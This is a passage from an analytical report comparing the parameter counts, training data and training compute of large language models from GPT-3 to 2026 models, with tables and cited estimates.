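These figures vary in quality. Those for Kimi K2 come from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). DeepSeek's later V3.2 is the same size as V3, and FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* reproduces DeepSeek's own comparison table, which gives 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Anyone can download these models and count their parameters. Meta gave the figures for Behemoth when it previewed the model, which was still in training. For Qwen3-Max, The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025) gives only "more than 1 trillion", citing a company blog post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose sizes Thompson (2026) lists, is far from the largest model of its year, but it is one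 of the few recent OpenAI models with a known size. It has fewer parameters than GPT-3, even when inactive ones are included.

The factor of 17 assumes that Grok has 3 trillion parameters, a figure that comes from a spoken remark by Elon Musk. While promoting the next model, Grok 5, by video at an investment conference on 14 November 2025, Musk said that "Grok 3 and 4 are based on a 3 trillion parameter model", according to The Singju Post's transcript. It is unclear from the remark how many of the parameters are active or how much Musk rounded the figure. Still, he had no obvious reason to understate the older models' size by much, and the outside estimates are compatible with 3 trillion.

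Three trillion parameters is 176 times as many as Turing-NLG had and five times as many as GShard had. So the disclosed figures support "a hundredfold" only if the comparison starts in the few months before GPT-3 came out.

Active parameter counts have hardly grown. GPT-3 uses about five times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, and 34 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Of the models in the table with a known active count, only Behemoth uses more than GPT-3. The rest can exceed GPT-3's training compute only by training on more tokens.

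An undisclosed model could in principle have reached 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times GPT-3, but there is no evidence that one did. Bojie Li's estimates from obscure facts, which Thompson reproduces, put GPT-5 at 4.1 trillion, or 23 times GPT-3. None of the 2025 models on that list has an upper bound above 12.2 trillion, or 70 times GPT-3, but the list leaves out GPT-4.5, which was probably larger than GPT-5. The growth since GPT-3 is therefore at least 17-fold.

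The average model downloaded from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, also had 17 times as many parameters in 2025 as in 2020, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The matching figures are a coincidence. The downloaded models averaged 217 million parameters until late 2022, about 1/800 as many as GPT-3, so the study tracks what ordinary users run. From 2020 to 2025, mixtures of experts became seven times as common among the downloads.

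### Growth before and after GPT-4

Most of the 17-fold increase had happened by March 2023. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion two years later, and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion after another two years and nine months. OpenAI never confirmed the GPT-4 figure, though it is widely accepted. If it is right, the record parameter count rose about tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and then only 1.7-fold in the nearly two years to Grok 3.

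In between, the leading models seem to have shrunk. Erdil calculates that models would have approached 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if the earlier trend had continued. But he estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, had around 400 billion.

The evidence for this is partly public. By late 2024, the best models that anyone could download were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, like GPT-3, both are smaller than GPT-3, and both did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. For the closed models, Erdil worked from speed and price:

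| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |

Erdil then modelled what it would cost to run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. To comfortably match GPT-4o's speed and price, the model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil says this could be off by a factor of two. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. With very good engineering, the original GPT-4 might barely have broken even at Sonnet's speed and price, so the conclusion that Sonnet is much smaller depends on assuming that Anthropic charges well above cost.

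Li's method yields estimates of 666 billion parameters for GPT-4 and 720 billion for GPT-4o, so it shows no shrinkage. Both intervals are wide, about threefold either way, and GPT-4o may have stored more facts per parameter after better training. The two methods also measure different things, since speed and price depend mainly on active parameters, while the number of facts a model can store depends more on the total. OpenAI could have made GPT-4o fast by activating a smaller share of its parameters, without cutting the total nearly as much. DeepSeek took a similar approach that same month with V3, which has 671 billion parameters and runs 37 billion of them at a time. The fall in active parameters after GPT-4 is well supported, but the fall in total parameters is much less so.

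### Why the growth stalled

Before GPT-4, developers chose a model's size mainly to get the best performance from a given amount of training. The number of users then grew rapidly, and the cost of running the model began to matter as much as the cost of training it. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and answering takes two. Running a model has therefore taken more computation than training it once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, as popular models do.

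This changes the best choice of size. If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training text, training takes the same compute, but the model costs half as much to run every time someone uses it. The smaller model may be slightly worse, but the developer can make up the difference by training it longer still. Erdil gives the example of Llama 3, for which Meta used much more training compute than for Llama 2 at the same size, 70 billion parameters.

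Distillation is another way to make small models better. A developer trains a large model, then trains a small one to match it, for instance on text the large one has written. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. If so, a company's largest model may be one it never sells, and the sizes of its products understate how large a model it has trained.

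Developers also changed how they divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling laws led them to favour very large models trained on little text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers favoured smaller models trained on more text, based on their Chinchilla research. According to Thompson, the recommended ratio rose from 1.7 to 20 tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of training compute, that makes the best model about 3.4 times smaller (the square root of 20 divided by 1.7). This correction happens only once, so it can explain a pause in growth but not a lasting decline.

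Reasoning models added another reason to keep models small. A chatbot used to be fast enough if it wrote as quickly as users read. A model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token it shows has to write much faster, which smaller models can do. Erdil's last reason is synthetic data, training text that a model generates. Generating it takes compute, so a developer can use far more compute for training without enlarging the model or training it on more tokens.

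Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, according to Stanford HAI, which credits the result to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Matching on several benchmarks doesn't show that the two models are equal overall. Small models tend to do worst on tests of factual knowledge, which depend on how much a model can store. According to DeepSeek's own description of its smaller V4 model, as reproduced by FriendliAI, that model trails the larger version on those tests.

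Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last. Better chips make larger models affordable, and larger models gain more from extra reasoning time, because a small model may lose track of a long text or miss complicated patterns. In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Grok 3 and Behemoth fit the first forecast. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max do not obviously fit it, and the sizes of most of the others are only estimates.

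What customers will pay also limits model size. Erdil estimates that existing hardware could run a model with 100 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. It would charge $3,000 per million output tokens, which begins to be comparable to the cost of hiring a person. Erdil guesses that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters with more reasoning time will be better value, but warns against putting much weight on this guess.

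### The models of 2026

Stanford HAI's finding that reported sizes have stayed near 1 trillion parameters for three years is based on data from February 2026, and it was soon out of date. That spring and summer, three Chinese developers published larger models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, with 95 billion active, according to its model card. Alibaba says the sparse design lets the model be very large and still run efficiently.

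These three models have 9 to 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3, which makes them close to Grok 4 in size, and unlike Grok 4 they are open to inspection. All three use fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have earlier models in the table with known active counts. Since those models, DeepSeek has multiplied its total parameters by 2.4 and its active parameters by only 1.3, while Moonshot has roughly tripled both.

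xAI, meanwhile, has moved in both directions. At the conference in November 2025, Musk announced Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model for the first quarter of 2026. In April, Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once, one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, without saying which would become Grok 5. By early December the company had released neither under that name, as 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports. The model that xAI was actually offering had become much smaller. In June, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a new Grok with 1.5 trillion parameters was about three times the size of the one then in service, which implies some 500 billion, a sixth of Grok 4. That is what one would expect if the cost of running models still holds their size down.

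The largest figure in circulation for a released model is a rumoured 10 trillion parameters, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, published before the launch, traces the figure to leaks, including posts by the X account ChrisGPT. 钛媒体 repeats the rumour for GPT-6 but says later in the same article that Astra has not reached 10 trillion. OpenAI has not confirmed any size. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is equally consistent with a much larger model or a longer training run.

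If the rumour is true, Astra has 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which is the same number M6 had in 2021. The larger of xAI's two unreleased models would also have that many. Either model would have to be 75% larger to have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

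## How much more data the models were trained on

Training data has grown far more than parameters have. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of open models released in spring 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times GPT-3's 300 billion. Several other large models from that time were trained on about half as much. The commonly cited hundredfold increase therefore holds for the models trained on the most data, while the increase for others is closer to fiftyfold. It is harder to tell how much of the increase is new text, because developers count every token a model processes, including repeats and text that other models wrote.

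### What GPT-3 read

Brown and colleagues mixed five sources and decided separately how often to draw on each:

| Source | Passes | Share of training | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. WebText2 consists of pages linked on the forum Reddit in posts that earned at least three points from users. Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from the internet.

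The number of passes can be calculated from the other two columns. Common Crawl's 60% share of 300 billion tokens is 180 billion, or 0.44 passes over the 410 billion available. For WebText2 the same calculation gives 3.5 passes, but the table lists 2.9. That figure fits the 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues counted in WebText2 better than the 19 billion in the table.

Counting each text once, GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion tokens: 180 billion from Common Crawl, 24 billion from Books2, and all of the three smaller sources. The other 60 billion or so training tokens were repeats.

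Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of web text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%, after removing near-duplicates and pages that did not resemble good reference texts. The 570 gigabytes must be a compressed size. WebText2 averages 4.2 bytes per token (96 gigabytes of text in 22.9 billion tokens), and at that rate the 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl would fill 1.7 terabytes.

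In 2020, OpenAI had twice as much text as it used to train GPT-3. Brown and colleagues deliberately repeated the better sources, accepting a little overfitting (learning the training text too exactly) in exchange for higher-quality training data. Much of the growth in training data since then has come from using text that already existed.

### The published counts

| Model | Date | Training tokens | Relative to GPT-3 |
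|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 300 billion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 49 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | more than 30 trillion | more than 100 |
| Qwen3 | spring 2025 | 36 trillion | 120 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 110 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 42 |

All of these figures come from the developers. DeepSeek repeats its V3 figure in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model built on V3. The Qwen3 figure is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Meta's figure for Llama 4 covers the data mixture for the whole family, including images and video.

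Training data grew 2.6-fold a year over five years, from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion. That is slightly slower than the long-run trend. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that the datasets for large language models have tripled every year since 2010. As with parameters, much of the increase came early. The same article gives almost 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, released in 2023, which would be 43 times GPT-3's count, though OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. Qwen3's count is less than three times that.

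None of the 2026 models in the table was trained on more tokens than Qwen3. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion, each more than twice V3's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have used more without publishing the figures.

### What a token count hides

Suppose that two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. The first uses web pages and books and goes through them once. The second has only 10 trillion tokens of human writing and fills up the rest:

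| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, read once | 15 trillion | 9 trillion |
| The best human text, 1 trillion tokens read twice | – | 2 trillion |
| Two rewritten versions of that best text | – | 2 trillion |
| Maths and code written by another model | – | 2 trillion |
| **Tokens in training** | **15 trillion** | **15 trillion** |
| **Different human-written tokens** | **15 trillion** | **10 trillion** |

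Models trained on similar numbers of tokens can differ in how much human writing they have seen, because some of the tokens may come from text generated by a language model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek says it used only plain web pages and e-books for V3's pretraining and added no synthetic data. Moonshot used a language model to rephrase some of Kimi K2's general-knowledge texts, each collection at most twice, and to rewrite mathematical documents as study notes. It doesn't say how many of the 15.5 trillion tokens came from this, so the difference in human writing between the two models can't be calculated.

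The second model in the example is not necessarily the worse one. *Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot compared repetition with rewriting on an early version of the model. Moonshot trained one copy on a set of Wikipedia texts repeated ten times, and another on ten different rephrasings of those texts, used once each. Both copies were therefore trained on about the same number of tokens and the same facts. The first then answered 23.8% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the second 28.9%. A third copy, trained on a single rephrasing repeated ten times, scored 27.4%, so most of the benefit came with the first rewriting. This is one test on one kind of text, and the Kimi team calls the use of synthetic data for further scaling an open question.

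Synthetic text also makes it uncertain whether Qwen3 was trained on a hundred times as much human writing as GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion different tokens, and a hundred times that is 24 trillion. Qwen3 reaches this only if repeats and synthetic text together make up less than 12 trillion of its 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen team reports that earlier Qwen models generated "trillions" of those tokens, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Trillions more came from PDF documents, which one model transcribed and another cleaned up, but this text ought to count because it is human in origin. Qwen3 may well reach the factor of 100, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 62 times as many different tokens as GPT-3 if none of its data was repeated, and fewer if some was.

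The training data for newer models can contain a much higher share of machine-written text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2, lists 21.6 terabytes of training data by type. Web pages and question-and-answer text make up only a quarter. The rest is mostly worked solutions, reasoning about code, planning, games and rewritten documents. Sizes on disk do not show how often the developers sampled each part, but a token count for such a model clearly does not measure how much of the web it was trained on.

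Tokens also differ in length. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) examined tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and inferred what text they were built on. It found that 99.1% of the text used for GPT-3's tokeniser was English, while 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was in other languages. A tokeniser built on English tends to cut other languages into more, shorter tokens. Qwen3's data covers 119 languages, so the choice of tokeniser affects its token count more than GPT-3's.

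The Korean company Motif Technologies measured this for several recent tokenisers, including its own, which can treat a frequent phrase such as "of the" as a single token:

| Tokeniser | Bytes per token, English | Bytes per token, Korean | Bytes per token, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 5.68 | 5.31 | 3.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.73 | 3.34 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4o | 4.70 | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.51 | 4.03 | 4.13 |

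*Motif 3* (2026) estimates that the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenisers, because its own tokens are longer. The model trained on fewer tokens than DeepSeek-V3, but probably on slightly more text when both are measured the same way. The correction is small when recent models are compared with GPT-3. GPT-3's tokeniser fitted about 4.2 bytes of English web text into a token, and those of DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba fit 4.5 to 4.7 bytes of English Wikipedia. If anything, token counts understate the growth in English text, by perhaps a tenth.

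Finally, two collections of the same size can differ in how carefully the developers chose the text. Stanford HAI describes a shift in research from collecting more data to removing duplicates, correcting labels and discarding weak material, and it cites evidence that training on a well-chosen part often beats training on everything. Its main example is Olmo 3, which achieved strong results with far fewer training tokens than other leading models. The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for subject, educational value and safety, and used the labels to choose the training mixture. GPT-3's developers also filtered heavily, and no one has measured how much more useful better filtering has made the newer tokens over the five years.

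### Tokens per parameter

GPT-3 read 1.7 tokens for each of its parameters. For the newer models the ratio depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones:

| Model | Tokens per parameter, total | Tokens per parameter, active |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 480 |
| Qwen3, largest version | 153 | 1,640 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 670 |

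From GPT-3 to Kimi K2, the number of training tokens per parameter rose ninefold by total parameters and about 280-fold by active ones. Kimi K2 and both DeepSeek models are close to the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla research recommended if all parameters are counted, but at 20 to 34 times that level if only active ones are. The recommendation comes from dense models, in which every parameter is active, so it doesn't directly show which count to use for these models.

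Qwen3's ratio is high by either count because its largest version is fairly small, with 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. The Qwen team trained the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same data, which makes 60,000 tokens per parameter. In 2020, OpenAI likewise trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. A large token count therefore doesn't mean that a model is large. None of the published models in these tables has both the most data and the most parameters, so multiplying the highest token count by the highest parameter count would describe a model that nobody is known to have trained.

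### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when a single training run would use all of it. In the 2024 revision, they use the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, to approximate the part of the web that search engines can reach. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so these central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each input, they get a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

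Other collections are smaller or harder to use. Common Crawl holds an estimated 130 trillion tokens. The whole web, including social networks and private messages, holds about 3,100 trillion. But Villalobos and colleagues point out that training on people's messages would be a grave breach of privacy, and that competing companies own the text.

They then adjust the 510 trillion tokens in two ways. Once duplicates are removed, only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on. Repeating the good text helps, but each further pass adds less, so they assume that repetition makes it worth three to five times its size. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028.

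The estimate of demand averages two projections. One starts from the largest datasets of 2024, at around 10 trillion tokens, and extends the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year. The other is based on how much compute developers will be able to afford. Demand would catch up with the supply of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. This would happen a year earlier if developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as is optimal for training compute, which takes about 2.2 times as much text for the same compute.

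Published datasets have so far grown more slowly than this. At 2.4-fold a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 58 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. If datasets grew at the old rate from Qwen3's 36 trillion, they would still reach 400 trillion in early 2028, or later if the pause since Qwen3 lasts. Developers may have paused because they find more text less useful, or because good text is already scarce. Stanford HAI reports that leading researchers believe it is scarce and speak of "peak data". The Kimi team also says it is trying to learn more from each token because the supply of high-quality human text is limited.

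The supply of new human text is also less certain than the growth of the web suggests. According to research by the company Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Developers who collect text from the web can therefore take in a good deal of synthetic data even if they don't deliberately add any.

### Whether synthetic text can fill the gap

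Language models can produce text in any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is more words than Qwen3 was trained on. Ten million typists working eight hours every day would write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Stanford HAI reviewed the research and found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human data in pretraining. Models can get worse when synthetic text replaces real text, but not if real text remains in the training data. Mixing the two can speed up training, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. Training on synthetic text alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but those results have not carried over to large general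 models. The evidence for using synthetic data is better in post-training.

This conflicts less with developers' practice than it may seem, because Alibaba and Moonshot add synthetic text to human text rather than replacing it. Much of what they add is mathematics and code. Villalobos and colleagues consider such subjects promising because a program can check the answers and discard wrong ones. There is no comparable check for an essay or a work of history.

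A second hundredfold increase, starting from Qwen3, would require 3,600 trillion tokens. That is seven times the median estimate for the indexed web and more than the estimate for the whole web, including private messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images and video would add 300 and 1,350 trillion tokens to the indexed web, for a total of only about 2,200 trillion. After their adjustments for quality and repetition, the indexed web would support a training run about 11 times the size of Qwen3's, or 4 to 28 times using the ranges for both adjustments with the median stock. A second hundredfold increase in human text is therefore very unlikely. Developers could still train on a hundred times as many tokens, but nearly all the added tokens would have to be repeats, rewrites or text generated by other models.

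## Training compute and where its growth came from

Among the models of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 has the highest estimated training compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,600 times that of GPT-3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has since passed it. Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra, or 3,000 times GPT-3. On these estimates, the commonly cited thousandfold increase is a little low. But the highest figure for a 2025 model with a published design is only 165 times GPT-3, so the thousandfold figure depends mainly on what outsiders infer about xAI's chips.

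### Ratios and trend lines

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Years between releases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1,600-fold | 5.1 | 4.2-fold |
| Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.9-fold | 1.2 | 1.7-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra | 3,000-fold | 6.3 | 3.6-fold |

The growth rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is fairly robust. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is three times too high or too low, compute grew between 3.4-fold and 5.2-fold a year. The rate from Grok 4 to Astra is much less certain. If both estimates have independent threefold errors, training Astra may have taken anywhere from less than half to nine times as much compute as training Grok 4.

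Epoch AI's higher figures, 5-fold a year and about 10,000-fold since 2020, describe a trend across many models, while the 1,600-fold and 3,000-fold increases each compare only two models. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of the top-five models' compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the annual growth, and its rise from start to end gives the total.

Such a line can start well below the largest model of 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives 4.05 × 10²² FLOP for T5, a Google model from 2019. Compared with T5, GPT-3 took nearly eight times as much compute and Grok 4 took 12,000 times as much. A line from about T5's level to about Grok 4's would therefore rise by roughly the amount Epoch AI reports.

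Small changes in the annual growth rate also make a large difference to the total. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year. At 5-fold a year, compute grows 10,000-fold in 5.7 years. Over the same period, it would grow 2,800-fold at 4-fold a year and 28,000-fold at 6-fold a year.

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tested the trend by extending it forward from GPT-3 and comparing the results with later models. The first two rows below are from that analysis, and the last two continue the calculation:

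| Model | Projection at 4-fold a year | Projection at 5-fold a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4 is within the projected range, but Astra is at about half the lower projection. If the estimates are roughly right, the record for training compute has grown more slowly since mid-2025 than in the five years before. The trend among the top five can keep rising during such a slowdown because other developers' models catch up with the record.

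According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception. Three 100-fold increases would have given GPT-6 a million times the training compute of GPT-3.

### Whether the three factors fit together

By the six-operation rule, a dense model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters and 100 times its training tokens would need

6 × 17.5 trillion × 30 trillion = 3.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

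which is 10,000 times GPT-3, not the 1,000 times in the common summary. The summary's three figures would fit only a mixture of experts that used a tenth of its 17.5 trillion parameters on each token. No known model of 2025 has that design.

For models with published designs, the same rule gives these multiples of GPT-3:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute if all parameters were active |
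|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 1.65 | 100 | 165 | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 49 | 10 | 190 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 52 | 9.5 | 300 |
| Qwen3, largest version | 0.13 | 120 | 15 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 0.28 | 110 | 31 | 1,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each do only about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, so their training data grew by a larger factor than their training compute.

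With Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the rule gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the preliminary figure in Epoch AI's list. Using Behemoth's total of 2 trillion parameters instead would overstate its compute sevenfold and produce the mistaken thousandfold increase shown in the last column.

Among the models of 2025, only xAI's have central estimates of training compute above 1,000 times that of GPT-3. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 480 times GPT-3, though it labels this figure speculative. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 exceeds 1,000 times GPT-3 only in the upper part of its range.

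Epoch AI's hardware-based estimates of training compute for xAI's models are hard to reconcile with the designs of other large models. If xAI trained Grok 3 on 30 trillion tokens, the estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 2.6 trillion active parameters, or 85% of the 3 trillion total that Musk gave. The five models in the table activate 3% to 14% of their parameters.

One possible explanation is that xAI used far more tokens, and another is that Grok 3 is less sparse than other models. The estimate may also be too high. The table below shows how many tokens a model with 3 trillion parameters would need to reach Epoch AI's estimate, and how many it would need to reach 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the result for Grok 3's chip-hours at 30% utilisation:

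| Share of parameters active | Tokens for 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens for 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2%, as in Kimi K2 | 800 trillion | 360 trillion |
| 14%, as in Behemoth | 180 trillion | 81 trillion |
| 25% | 100 trillion | 47 trillion |
| 50% | 51 trillion | 23 trillion |
| 85% | 30 trillion | 14 trillion |

More tokens alone probably don't explain Grok 3's training compute. If the model were as sparse as Kimi K2, Epoch AI's compute estimate would imply more training text than the median estimate for the whole indexed web. Even if it were only as sparse as Behemoth, xAI would have needed five times as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3. A less sparse model would need fewer tokens but would be expensive to run. With 1.5 trillion active parameters, it would do nearly nine times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3.

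The lower estimate is easier to explain. With a quarter of its parameters active, Grok 3 could have reached 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 47 trillion tokens, about 30% more tokens than Qwen3 used. Its compute would then be 670 times GPT-3's. This suggests that the true figure is more likely to be below Epoch AI's estimate than above it, although xAI may have chosen an unusual design or repeated its data many times.

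Reinforcement learning could also account for part of the gap, since it adds compute but no pretraining tokens. It could matter for Grok 4, but it explains little of the gap for Grok 3, which had much less of it. Estimated chip-hours rise from about 200 million for Grok 3 to 246 million for Grok 4, so if the two models share a base, the additional training makes up less than a fifth of Grok 4's chip-hours.

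### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three trends since 2018 among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
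| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |

The three factors multiply, so Epoch AI calculates each one's share of the growth by dividing its logarithm by the sum of all three logarithms. The number of chips, with a factor of 1.69, accounts for about 40% of the growth, and for 48% among the top five models.

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute that Epoch AI measured directly. They differ because some models lack one or two of the three figures. For models with all three, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. Better utilisation may also have contributed about 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had a utilisation figure.

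*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by studying the machines, using data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The leading systems became 2.5 times as fast each year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Companies' leading systems became 3.0 times as fast each year when each chip's speed is measured in its fastest number format. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year, so the compute available per run grew 4.2-fold a year. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI researchers worked on both and some of the data is the same.

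In 2020, Microsoft said that a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips it had built for OpenAI was one of the five most powerful in the world. According to Patterson and colleagues, training GPT-3 took 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 graphics chips.

| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 V100s | 100,000 to 200,000, mostly H100s | 10 to 20 |
| Chip-hours | 3.6 million | 246 million | 69 |
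| Peak operations per chip per second | 125 trillion | 989 trillion | 7.9 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 57%, implied by the estimates | 2.9 |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 |

The ratios for chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation multiply to the total of about 1,600. Most of the increase comes from chip-hours, but it is difficult to tell how much of that came from more chips and how much from longer training. xAI probably pretrained the model on 100,000 chips and used up to 200,000 for reinforcement learning. The 246 million chip-hours would take 103 days on 100,000 chips and 51 days on 200,000, compared with about two weeks for GPT-3.

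Utilisation is the least certain figure in the table. GPT-3's 20% comes from OpenAI's measurement of 24.6 trillion operations per chip per second, but there is no such measurement for Grok 4. If Grok 4's utilisation was really 40%, training it took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

OpenAI could probably have trained a larger model in 2020 if it had been willing to spend more. Pilz and colleagues report that Summit, a US government supercomputer, already had 27,648 V100 chips in January 2019, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus, the system used for Grok 4, had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's speed. Governments owned most of the largest systems in 2019. Companies then built much larger ones because they expected to make money from the models.

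### Money, power and emissions

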